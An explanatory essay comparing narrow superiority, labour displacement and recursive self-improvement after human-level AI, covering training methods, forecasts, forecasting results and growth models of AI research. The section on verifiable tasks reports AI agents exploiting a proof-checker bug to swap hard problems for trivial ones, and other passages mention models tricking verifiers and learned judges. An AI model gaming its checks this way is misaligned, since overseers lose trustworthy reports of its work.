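# After human-level AI: narrow superiority, the replacement of human labour, and recursive self-improvement

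## The three outcomes and the terms needed to compare them

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) usually means a computer system that does intellectual work about as well as people do. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have asked what would follow it for almost as long as electronic computers have existed. Most of their forecasts describe one of three outcomes or a mixture of them.

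Under *narrow superiority*, AI far exceeds people in some domains, mainly those with checkable answers, and stays near or below them in the rest. For example, a system might prove theorems that no mathematician has managed to prove, but run a corner shop badly, ordering too much milk before a holiday weekend and believing the same supplier's excuse three times.

*Labour displacement* requires less exceptional performance. It happens when AI can do most paid tasks as well as people at lower cost, and employers use it instead. An insurance firm with 2,000 staff might keep 150 of them to visit damaged buildings and sign off the largest claims. Software would handle the remaining paperwork, and it would not need to be better than the clerks it replaced.

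*Recursive self-improvement* means that AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, which then does still more of it. For example, a laboratory's current model writes most of the training code for next year's model and runs most of the experiments. Next year's model then does the same for its own successor, with less human help.

People often associate recursive self-improvement with two stronger ideas. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers, computing power and other outside inputs stop growing. An *intelligence explosion* compresses years of AI progress into months or less, though some economists use the phrase only for growth without limit in finite time, which certain growth equations produce. A laboratory could have recursive self-improvement without either. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher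 Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" even for cases where people still do nearly all the work or the gains soon dwindle.

In December 2026 the leading models are better than most people at much of mathematics and programming. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists recent results that include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Genewein and colleagues still judge current models not general enough to count as human-level.

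### How the systems learn

Developers build a modern language model in stages. In *pretraining*, they show a large neural network a vast amount of human text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next piece of text well. This gives the model broad knowledge of what people have written down.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This stage used to be a small step after pretraining. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the past year the later stages of training, many of them built on artificial reinforcement-learning tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more.

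The source of the scores therefore matters a great deal. A *verifiable task* is one whose result a developer can check cheaply, quickly and reliably. Writing a formal proof is verifiable because a small program can accept or reject every step, and so is writing code that has good tests. Deciding whether a shop should stop selling newspapers is not, because the effect on profit takes months to show and is then hard to separate from the effects of the weather and a new competitor. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* is training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the procedure adjusts it towards those that an automatic checker accepts.

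Reliability is the hard part of that definition to satisfy, even in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues recount a study in which a group of AI agents (models that act over many steps towards a goal) had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, although some agents denounced it and tried to alert the organisers. Verifiability is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, and it depends on the checker as much as the task.

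When no automatic checker exists, developers can use a *learned judge*, a model trained to score another model's work. A judge trained on lawyers' ratings of legal memos could grade thousands of new memos an hour. But it could also give high scores to memos that only resemble good ones, and a model trained heavily to raise its scores would have many chances to learn to write such memos.

Most models stop learning when training ends, because developers freeze the parameters before release. In *online learning*, a system keeps learning during use from the results of its own actions. Researchers call this *continual learning* when they emphasise keeping old skills while adding new ones. Some also use that term for a model that saves notes and rereads them later, since the notes change its behaviour even though its parameters haven't changed.

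*Self-learning* is training in which the system produces its own tasks, attempts or feedback. It can happen entirely before release, so it doesn't imply online learning. *Transfer* is improvement on tasks that a system was not trained on. If practice on proofs and code also made a system better at running a shop, narrow superiority would be temporary. Otherwise, developers would need another way to teach shopkeeping, such as feedback from a trained judge model or long experience running real shops.

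### Game programs

Board games provide the clearest historical case of superiority that stayed in its domain. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game startled expert commentators. Its successor AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself.

Later proposals for self-improving AI borrow from AlphaZero's method. A neural network takes a position as input, identifies promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search procedure uses this output to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone. The program plays games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and predict the results. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the stronger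 search produces better examples for the next round of training.

AlphaZero's training was a small recursive loop that ended in a plateau, and Genewein and colleagues cite it as an instance of repeated self-improvement running into diminishing returns. The improvement was also confined to board games. AlphaZero had a perfect, freely available simulator, and every game ended in an indisputable result, but the result of a chess game gives information only about chess. The developers had to train a new network for each game. AlphaZero therefore shows that a system can gain enormous skill in one domain without human examples and still have none in a neighbouring domain. It doesn't settle how far language models' training will transfer, because they start from a much wider base, with pretraining that has already exposed them to law and bookkeeping as well as chess.

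### What "human-level" can mean

Forecasts of all three outcomes start from "human-level" AI, which can mean at least three things: AI that matches people on a test, in one job, or in all jobs.

Tests are the easiest to run. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a battery of cognitive tests to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), the common term for AI with human breadth. The results were "jagged", with high scores on some tests and very low scores on others. They also revealed workarounds, such as looking facts up in a document store to make up for a weak memory. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares systems with people on ten mental faculties and treats a shortfall in any one as proof that a system lacks human generality. According to the same paper, the practical effects of such a shortfall are still poorly understood.

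The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, has a more basic objection. Designers of human tests assume that everyone taking them shares the basic features of human intelligence. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly remember a client's name a week later, so the exam doesn't test for it. A machine that passes the same exam may not be able to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that claims of human-level performance often don't state which humans are being compared, and that the person making the claim often picks the tasks. Coding better than the average person, for example, is a very low bar, because the average person cannot code.

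Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, preferred to test AI on jobs rather than exams. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes his "employment test", under which programs must have at least the potential to completely automate economically important jobs. This is a harder standard than an exam because a job combines many tasks, and doing one of them badly can mean failing at the whole job. But the test can also overstate a program's abilities because, as Davis observes, a new technology often transforms a process instead of copying what the workers did. An insurer might redesign its claims forms so that software can handle them, then lay off its clerks even though no machine ever did their original job.

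Forecast dates are much later when the standard extends to every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of machine-learning researchers, asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when all occupations would be fully automatable. In the 2023 round of the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the two dates were about 70 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. The researchers gave full automation of occupations a 50% chance by 2116, even though the instructions told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. These forecasts are now old, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust any forecast of "human-level AI" that doesn't define the term.

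The choice of standard also changes which outcome seems near. Narrow superiority has arrived by the standard of tests in mathematics and programming, but large-scale labour displacement can look remote when all jobs are considered. Recursive self-improvement depends mainly on one occupation, AI research, and could in principle begin while machines still fail at most others. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which would not by itself be enough to automate AI research, because the median person could not do it. They add, however, that the first such system would already be superhuman at many tasks, and those may well include the ones AI research requires.

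### Where the three ideas come from

I. J. Good's early essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes all three outcomes. Good, a British statistician, imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected this to lead to an "explosive" development of science, faster than any before, and to unemployment caused by efficient robots that the main machines had designed. He also considered that machines might reach a ceiling and prove "merely fantastically useful" for work that needs a huge memory and little intelligence. He thought this unlikely and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

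The better-known version dates from 1965, when Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought this was more likely than not to happen within the twentieth century, according to the quotation archive organism.earth. Ord adds a step that Good left unstated, which is that the process must repeat, so each system has to be good enough at AI research to build a better one. Good's definition is stronger than the argument needs, because a machine that excelled only at designing machines would be enough. It also leaves open how much harder each further improvement becomes.

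*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised systems rather than a single machine. Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this "comprehensive AI services". The services cover tasks such as translation, design and driving, and some of them develop new services. In this account, recursive improvement happens across a whole industry as developers automate one research task after another, and no program has to rewrite itself. Drexler also separates the ability to learn from competence at a task. A translation system can be superb without containing the machinery that trained it. A fleet of cars can send driving data to a central developer, which trains the next version for all of them, so the service improves through use although no individual car learns on the road.

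Drexler's main argument is that advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks bit by bit, and since the remaining tasks of AI research are human tasks, people will be able to automate those too. The argument is valid, but Drexler adopts the first premise as a hypothesis, and anyone who expects narrow superiority to last would reject it. Drexler also expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He anticipated the learned judge by proposing models that predict human approval, trained on everything from law and history to advice columns.

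The economic strand came to prominence through OpenAI, whose 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses paid work as the standard, but outperforming workers doesn't necessarily mean replacing them, which also depends on price and employers' choices. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles that focus less on a future AGI and more on present concerns about power.

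### Four pathways beyond human level

The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues is the fullest recent account of what might come after human-level AI. It describes four ways to get from AGI to artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms, in virtually every field, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. AlphaGo does not meet this definition, and neither does AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in only one domain.

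One possibility is scaling, which means continuing current trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Nobody knows how much each tenfold increase will improve AI systems' abilities.

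The second pathway is a new paradigm that departs from today's method of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Such paradigms are close to impossible to forecast. Another pathway is collectives of agents. Even if no single system ever rose above human level, developers could run millions of copies that divide up problems as a company or a scientific field does. Whether near-identical copies gain much from working together is an open question.

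The last outcome is recursive improvement, which the report breaks down by mechanism. AI systems can write better code and chip designs for their successors. They can also produce data, such as proofs, tools and worked solutions, from which later systems learn. AlphaZero improved this way while its design stayed fixed. Or groups of agents can specialise and put the resources they save into further specialisation. The main obstacle, according to the report, is the "Evaluation Problem". Improvement needs scores, and nobody has a quick, trustworthy way to score general ability beyond the human level. If that problem persists, AI systems might keep improving at proofs and code but stall elsewhere, which would be narrow superiority on a larger scale.

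The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, describes an early stall of this sort. Each domain needs its own verifier, the models learn to trick the verifiers, and progress settles into useful but narrow products. The scenario is not evidence, but it shows how a training method that produces impressive results in mathematics could have little effect on most other work.

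The Google DeepMind report gives labour displacement no pathway of its own, because it may not need one. Even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow, the work they can already do could keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work kept falling fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They use the term "cognitive industrialization" for the result, in which whatever today's systems can do becomes a cheap commodity. A plateau in ability would therefore not protect every job. Lower costs alone would still fall far short of replacing most workers, since they help only with tasks the systems can already perform, and the remaining human tasks could become bottlenecks.

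The pathways can run in parallel, and so can the outcomes. AI might first far surpass humans in programming and mathematics, use those skills to speed up AI research, and only later become good enough at ordinary office work to displace the people who do it. In Good's 1962 essay, the intelligence explosion also comes before the unemployment. The order could also reverse, with revenue from automated office work paying for the computers that AI systems then use for research. Or a laboratory could automate most of its own research, make rapid progress for a few years and then run into the Evaluation Problem while its models still can't run a shop.

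## What each outcome has to assume

Disagreements about which of the three outcomes will follow human-level AI mostly come down to six assumptions:

- (a) Training can take AI past human level where answers are cheap to check.
- (b) Training can take AI past human level where answers are not cheap to check.
- (c) AI becomes cheap and reliable enough for employers to adopt it across most paid work, physical work included.
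- (d) AI research is itself mostly checkable.
- (e) Each gain in capability raises research output by enough to outrun diminishing returns.
- (f) Gains in checkable skills spread to other skills.

Assumption (a) already holds for Go and for much of mathematics and programming. The others are in dispute.

Wide adoption (c) is demanding because a job involves many tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of truck drivers, who also keep food cold, inspect the vehicle twice a day, make small repairs, unload freight and deal with paperwork. A haulage firm whose software drove perfectly on motorways would still need somebody to do the other tasks.

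Some parts of AI research are easier to check than others (d). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the work into implementing experiments, which means writing and running code, and selecting them, which means deciding what to try and what the results imply. Code is fairly easy to test, but skill at selecting experiments, which researchers call *research taste*, is harder to score. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take new science and not just more engineering. In a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026), Lifland recalled that in his group's newer model, even unlimited coding skill would speed up software research only about 15-fold, because coders would run short of computing power and good experiments to run. He therefore thinks a very fast intelligence explosion would probably come mostly from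 research taste.

That means assumption (d) has to hold for the part of research that is hardest to check. It might hold, because a laboratory can have a system predict how an experiment will turn out, then run the experiment and score the prediction, all inside its own data centre. But Lifland said that essentially nobody had published measurements of how fast AI's research taste improves.

Diminishing returns (e) set in because researchers find the easy improvements first. In Lifland's account, making AI software ten times more efficient requires accumulated research to grow by a factor of 10^β, and then raises research effort by a factor of 10^M. Progress speeds up despite diminishing returns if M is greater than β. Suppose β is 1, so each tenfold gain needs ten times as much research as the one before. If M is 0.5, research effort rises only about threefold, and each gain takes about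 three times as long as the last. If M is 1.2, effort rises about sixteenfold, and each gain takes less time than the last.

| Assumption | Narrow superiority | Labour displacement | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) AI passes human level where answers are cheap to check | Required | Not required | Required |
| (b) AI passes human level where they are not | Must fail | Not required | Not required |
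| (c) AI is cheap, reliable and widely adopted | Not required | Required | Required only inside AI companies |
| (d) AI research is mostly checkable | Not required | Not required | Required, unless (b) holds |
| (e) Gains outrun diminishing returns | Not required | Not required | Required for progress to keep speeding up |
| (f) Checkable gains spread to other skills | Must fail | Not required | Not required |

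Narrow superiority requires few assumptions if it describes only a single moment. For it to last, both (b) and (f) must fail.

To displace human labour, AI only has to do ordinary work competently and at a lower price than people. A model can gain much of that competence by imitating what skilled people have written, without an automatic way to check its answers. Displacement could therefore advance one task at a time while the best negotiators and shopkeepers were still human. The main obstacles are reliability, price, the limits of robots and employers' habits.

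Recursive self-improvement depends mainly on automating one occupation, AI research, so only a few companies need to adopt the systems. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* observes that AI laboratories are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. Assumptions (a), (d) and (e) would be enough for a laboratory to automate its own research, and its models could keep improving at AI research for years while insurers still employed clerks.

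### The step from AI research to everything else

Many forecasts of self-improvement also make assumption (f). In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, companies build expert-level systems early in 2027, these systems automate AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. Superintelligence here means being much better than the best person at every cognitive task, including running shops.

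Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, reached this timetable by imagining a series of milestones. For each one, they estimated how long people would need to reach the next without AI's help and with no increase in the computing power used for training. They then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone (median) |
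|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | About 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years |
| General superintelligence | 2,000 times | – |

The last step takes a system that is vastly better than people at AI research and makes it vastly better at everything. People would need 95 years for this step, but with a speed-up that rises from 250 times to 2,000 times, it takes about two months. The 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to a million years for the human time, and from about four days to more than a century for the calendar time.

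Most of the last step is getting still better at AI research, and extending to all other cognitive work makes up only about a third. Kokotajlo and Lifland justify this small share by saying "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains", especially if the training environments teach general skills. They cite no experiment for this, and a later note acknowledges that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

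The arithmetic also makes the assumption look safer than it is. If people would need 1,000 years of research to extend AI's skills to all other work, systems that research 1,000 times faster would still finish in one year. Dividing by a speed-up works for delays that more research can shorten, but works badly for delays like waiting a year to find out whether a shop made a profit. Kokotajlo and Lifland do consider slow steps such as gathering human data, and they expect synthetic data, which AI systems generate, to reduce these delays.

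AI research draws on planning, judgement and the management of other agents, all of which are useful in other work. Some economists suspect that it needs such broad abilities that machines might automate it after general labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree about the breadth, but expect companies to automate AI research early because the incentives are strong, the work is cognitive and data are easy to obtain. If the ease of obtaining data explains why AI research comes first, it is also a reason to expect less from AI in jobs where data are scarce.

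Lifland has since lengthened the timetable. In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026, his median estimate for going from an automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and his 80th percentile was about ten. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a more than 60% chance that AI research will happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns a system that could build its own successor, and he describes the future after that as nearly impossible to forecast.

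### Practice and deployment

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the last step. It accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre cut off from the economy could then produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an isolated AI would keep raising its benchmark scores, but the gains would not carry over to the outside world.

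Reed begins by claiming that AI systems become good at what they practise. Models have outscored law graduates on the bar exam but are not close to being able to practise law. Companies also buy purpose-built training environments in which an engineer may spend a week correcting a single observed failure. Reed reasons that if practice at some tasks improved most others, companies wouldn't need to buy skills one at a time and would have published good evidence of this wider improvement by now.

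This is fair evidence that transfer is weaker than the optimists hoped. It isn't conclusive, because a company in a hurry would pay for direct practice even if transfer were quite good.

Reed also argues that for most tasks the data needed for practice do not exist. The internet holds a huge amount of working code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other jobs it holds descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most occupations are in that position now.

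The economics newsletter Noahpinion gives a good example while making a different argument. The German firm Zeiss makes mirrors for chip-making machines that hardly any other company can match, and nobody, even at Zeiss, can fully explain how. The knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread across many employees. A model couldn't learn them by reading, because nobody has written them down. An AI system could learn them from smart glasses and sensors in a factory, but somebody would first have to install the sensors, which also supports Reed's argument.

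The obvious answer is that future systems will need much less data. AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, some passably after ten or twenty hours, and sees no reason why AI's data efficiency should stop at the human level. Reed replies that efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data, which is true, but few jobs have none. A teenager has spent years as a passenger and pedestrian before driving for the first time, and a language model has read a great deal about shops. The teenager still needs the ten hours in a real car, so the disagreement is about how much real practice a well-prepared learner needs. If each job takes ten hours of practice, deployment will be quick, but if it takes ten years, Reed's conclusion stands.

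Reed also denies that simulation can fill the gap, for two reasons. First, automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulated skill was real. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test based on real software projects. Second, he draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that market participants reveal what they want only by choosing, so the information a seller needs doesn't exist until the seller makes an offer. Reed gives the example of a twelve-hour board game. He plans for weeks, but his plans stop matching the game within minutes because the other players do things he didn't foresee.

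The argument from markets is strong for work that depends on what particular people will do next, such as launching a product or negotiating a ceasefire. It is weaker for bookkeeping, structural engineering or reading X-rays, where the rules, the physics or the patient's later diagnosis determine the right answer regardless of what customers want.

AI systems can also get some practice from old records. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers of systems that forecast world events restrict a model to information from before a past event, let it predict the outcome, adjust its instructions and run it again. The systems have become about as accurate as the best people at a task that depends heavily on human behaviour, without anyone first deploying them in governments or armies. Forecasting suits this method because every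 prediction can eventually be checked against what happened. The same is true of credit decisions, insurance pricing and stock control, for which firms hold decades of records, though an AI company would still have to persuade the firms to share them.

Reed also considers the objection that automated researchers might invent a superb method of continual learning inside the data centre, so that the system could learn everything else after release. He doubts that they could recognise such a method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This is the least convincing part of his argument, because researchers could hide whole domains from a system, such as unfamiliar games, programming languages or scientific datasets, and measure how quickly each candidate method learned them. These tests would not prove that the best method could learn to sell insurance, but they would be far better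 than no tests.

Reed's argument supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. Broad superintelligence probably needs contact with the world in many fields, and a timetable that allows two months for the last step leaves little time for it, but the contact need not be slow. AI Futures Project cites surveys, already old, in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and 62% of programmers used AI to write code. A single developer can also pool what many copies of a system learn, as with Drexler's fleet of cars. Reed concedes that a laboratory might get around reluctant customers by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, though this would take time and a great deal of money.

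Reed's argument implies a different order of outcomes from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which general superintelligence comes first and then spreads through the economy. If Reed is right, systems have to enter ordinary workplaces before they can become superhuman at ordinary work, so a good deal of labour displacement might come first. He suggests that AI companies may take over industries one by one and run them from end to end.

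### The case for specialised systems

Narrowness might also be the better design. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that AI researchers should stop aiming for generality. They say people are specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen seems superb at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and an ordinary computer program beats him easily.

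Goldfeder and colleagues base their theoretical argument on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method works best on every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems because its assumptions fit them does worse on others. Resources are also limited, so a system that takes on more tasks has less for each. In practice, training on several tasks can cause *negative transfer*, where learning one task makes a model worse at another because both compete for the same parameters. They point to AlphaFold, which became accurate by specialising in proteins, and doubt that a machine that also folded laundry could match it.

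Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the human brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough time, memory or data, so the point matters little in practice. That seems right, but it doesn't make the "no free lunch" theorem a good argument about jobs, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including endless patternless ones that nobody will want to solve. Paid work is a tiny subset of those problems, and its tasks are closely related. Accountancy, law and shopkeeping all use language, arithmetic and some understanding of what other people want, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when they share structure. They also describe large models that send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters,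 which they treat as a concession to specialisation, but a user would still see one system that does many things.

The proposal would not keep AI narrow even if every developer adopted it. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and would measure these systems by how quickly they learn. A thousand specialists, each better than any person at its own job, would together amount to broad superiority spread across separate systems, much like Drexler's collection of services. The researchers' argument is good guidance for building a protein-folding system, but they don't address what training signal would make a specialist AI shopkeeper better than a human one.

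### Tasks with little room above human skill

AI may not pull far ahead of people, however it is trained. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people in many fields already perform close to the limit of what is possible, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and is what they call "irreducible error". They consider chess a misleading guide because it rewards fast calculation, at which people are weak. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Subjects in existing persuasion tests, they note, have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded.

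The forecasting prediction is the easier one to test. Metaculus, a platform for forecasting tournaments, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the AI team trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, though four of the ten still beat every individual AI system. In a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an AI system finished first for the first time on 5 September 2026. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now considers them close.

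Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar result in July 2026 on another test, though its human forecasts date from 2024. *Superforecasters* are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) examined 527 forecasters on the same test. Most had enough settled questions to compare with the market prices they had been given, and none reliably beat those prices.

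The prediction has held so far, but it has hardly been tested. When a system reaches human level, it looks the same whether it is about to level off at the human limit or go past it. The AI team's small gain between spring and summer 2026 could be the start of a plateau, or it could be noise. Failing to beat a market price doesn't prove there is a limit either, because the price already pools the judgement of many traders.

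Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much room is left for forecasting to improve. One source of pessimism is a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. But sports leagues deliberately keep results uncertain by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Politics is more predictable. Professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on blind guessing by 0.13 in Brier score (the average squared error of a set of probabilities), compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study.

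Astral Codex Ten then makes three guesses at the ceiling, based on the size of past advances, including chess programs' lead over the best human players. If a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the guess. The figures are rough, and the highest depends on an analogy with chess that Narayanan and Kapoor would reject. Astral Codex Ten gives odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best people.

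But even at the 62% figure, most of the uncertainty remains. An insurer pricing thousands of political risks would pay well for a few extra percentage points, but no forecaster would dominate political forecasting as AlphaZero dominates chess. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right that AI's lead will be modest but wrong that it won't be meaningful. It is unclear how far this extends beyond forecasting, because chance matters a great deal in elections but much less in designing a bridge or diagnosing a rash.

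A ceiling near human skill would give workers little protection, as would a plateau in AI's abilities. Noahpinion takes seriously the idea that intelligence has diminishing returns, which the AI researcher François Chollet compares to making a nearly spherical ball rounder. Even with such a ceiling, a company could run more copies of a program whenever it bought more computers, while the supply of skilled people grows slowly. An AI claims assessor no better than a good human one could work on 10,000 claims at once.

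## Mathematical models of AI improving AI

Assumption (e) is that each gain in AI raises research output by enough to outweigh diminishing returns. This is a claim about rates of growth, and economists already had equations for it. Most of the models in this section adapt the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how new ideas drive economic growth.

### The growth equation

Let A stand for the quality of AI software. Most papers measure it by *algorithmic efficiency*, so A doubles when developers can reach the same ability with half the computing power. Let L be the amount of research labour. In the notation that Ord uses, Jones's equation is

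dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and δ is the productivity of a single researcher.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating each other's experiments or waiting for each other's results. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

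The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, a research group of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the group adds the same absolute amount every year, so if the first doubling of A took 4.5 months, the next would take 9 and the one after that 18. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). β is therefore clearly above zero in those fields.

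Now suppose AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many automated researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting a constant times A in place of L gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Lifland's rule that M must exceed β has the same form.

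Letting L rise in proportion to A makes sense when A measures how efficiently a model runs. But the available estimates measure how efficiently developers can *train* a model, and more efficient training gives them a smarter model instead of more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that such a gain is as useful as a proportional increase in the number of researchers, but they call this assumption potentially questionable. Ord adds that a mathematical model in which efficiency only adds workers describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out growth in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could work on becoming smarter as well as more efficient.

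Papers usually sum up the condition for acceleration in one number, r, but they use the letter for two different quantities. For Chan and colleagues, r is λ divided by β, the *returns to research effort*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For Ord, r is the exponent in the last equation, 1+λ−β. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns to research effort are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. The two are equal when β is 1, and because some estimates of β are very close to 1, a reader can easily miss the difference. From here on, r means the returns to research effort.

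### Estimates from the history of AI research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both have tripled every year for a long time, r is about 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) found that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which puts r above 1.

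Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r separately for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are very wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

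Chan and colleagues calculate what the central estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Training efficiency currently doubles about every 4.5 months, so the following doublings would take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and so on. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

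The λ value of 1.40 is odd, because the exponent is supposed to allow for duplicated effort and Ord's version of the equation caps it at 1. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers made each other more productive and never duplicated work. It may be an artefact of the data. Ho and Whitfill counted only the people who publish papers in a field, and if the number of helpers in neighbouring fields was growing even faster, some of their work would be wrongly attributed to the published authors. With a more sensible λ of 1, and β lowered to keep r the same, progress still reaches the tenfold pace, but after about 23 months instead of 17.

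A λ of 1.40 also gives absurd results if taken literally over a wide range. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. A model needs roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work, so this is equivalent to about 20 million full-time researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. If a thousandfold increase in labour worked at an exponent of 1.40, research would go 16,000 times faster on the day of full automation. Chan and colleagues cautiously leave out this jump and start from today's pace. They also acknowledge that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

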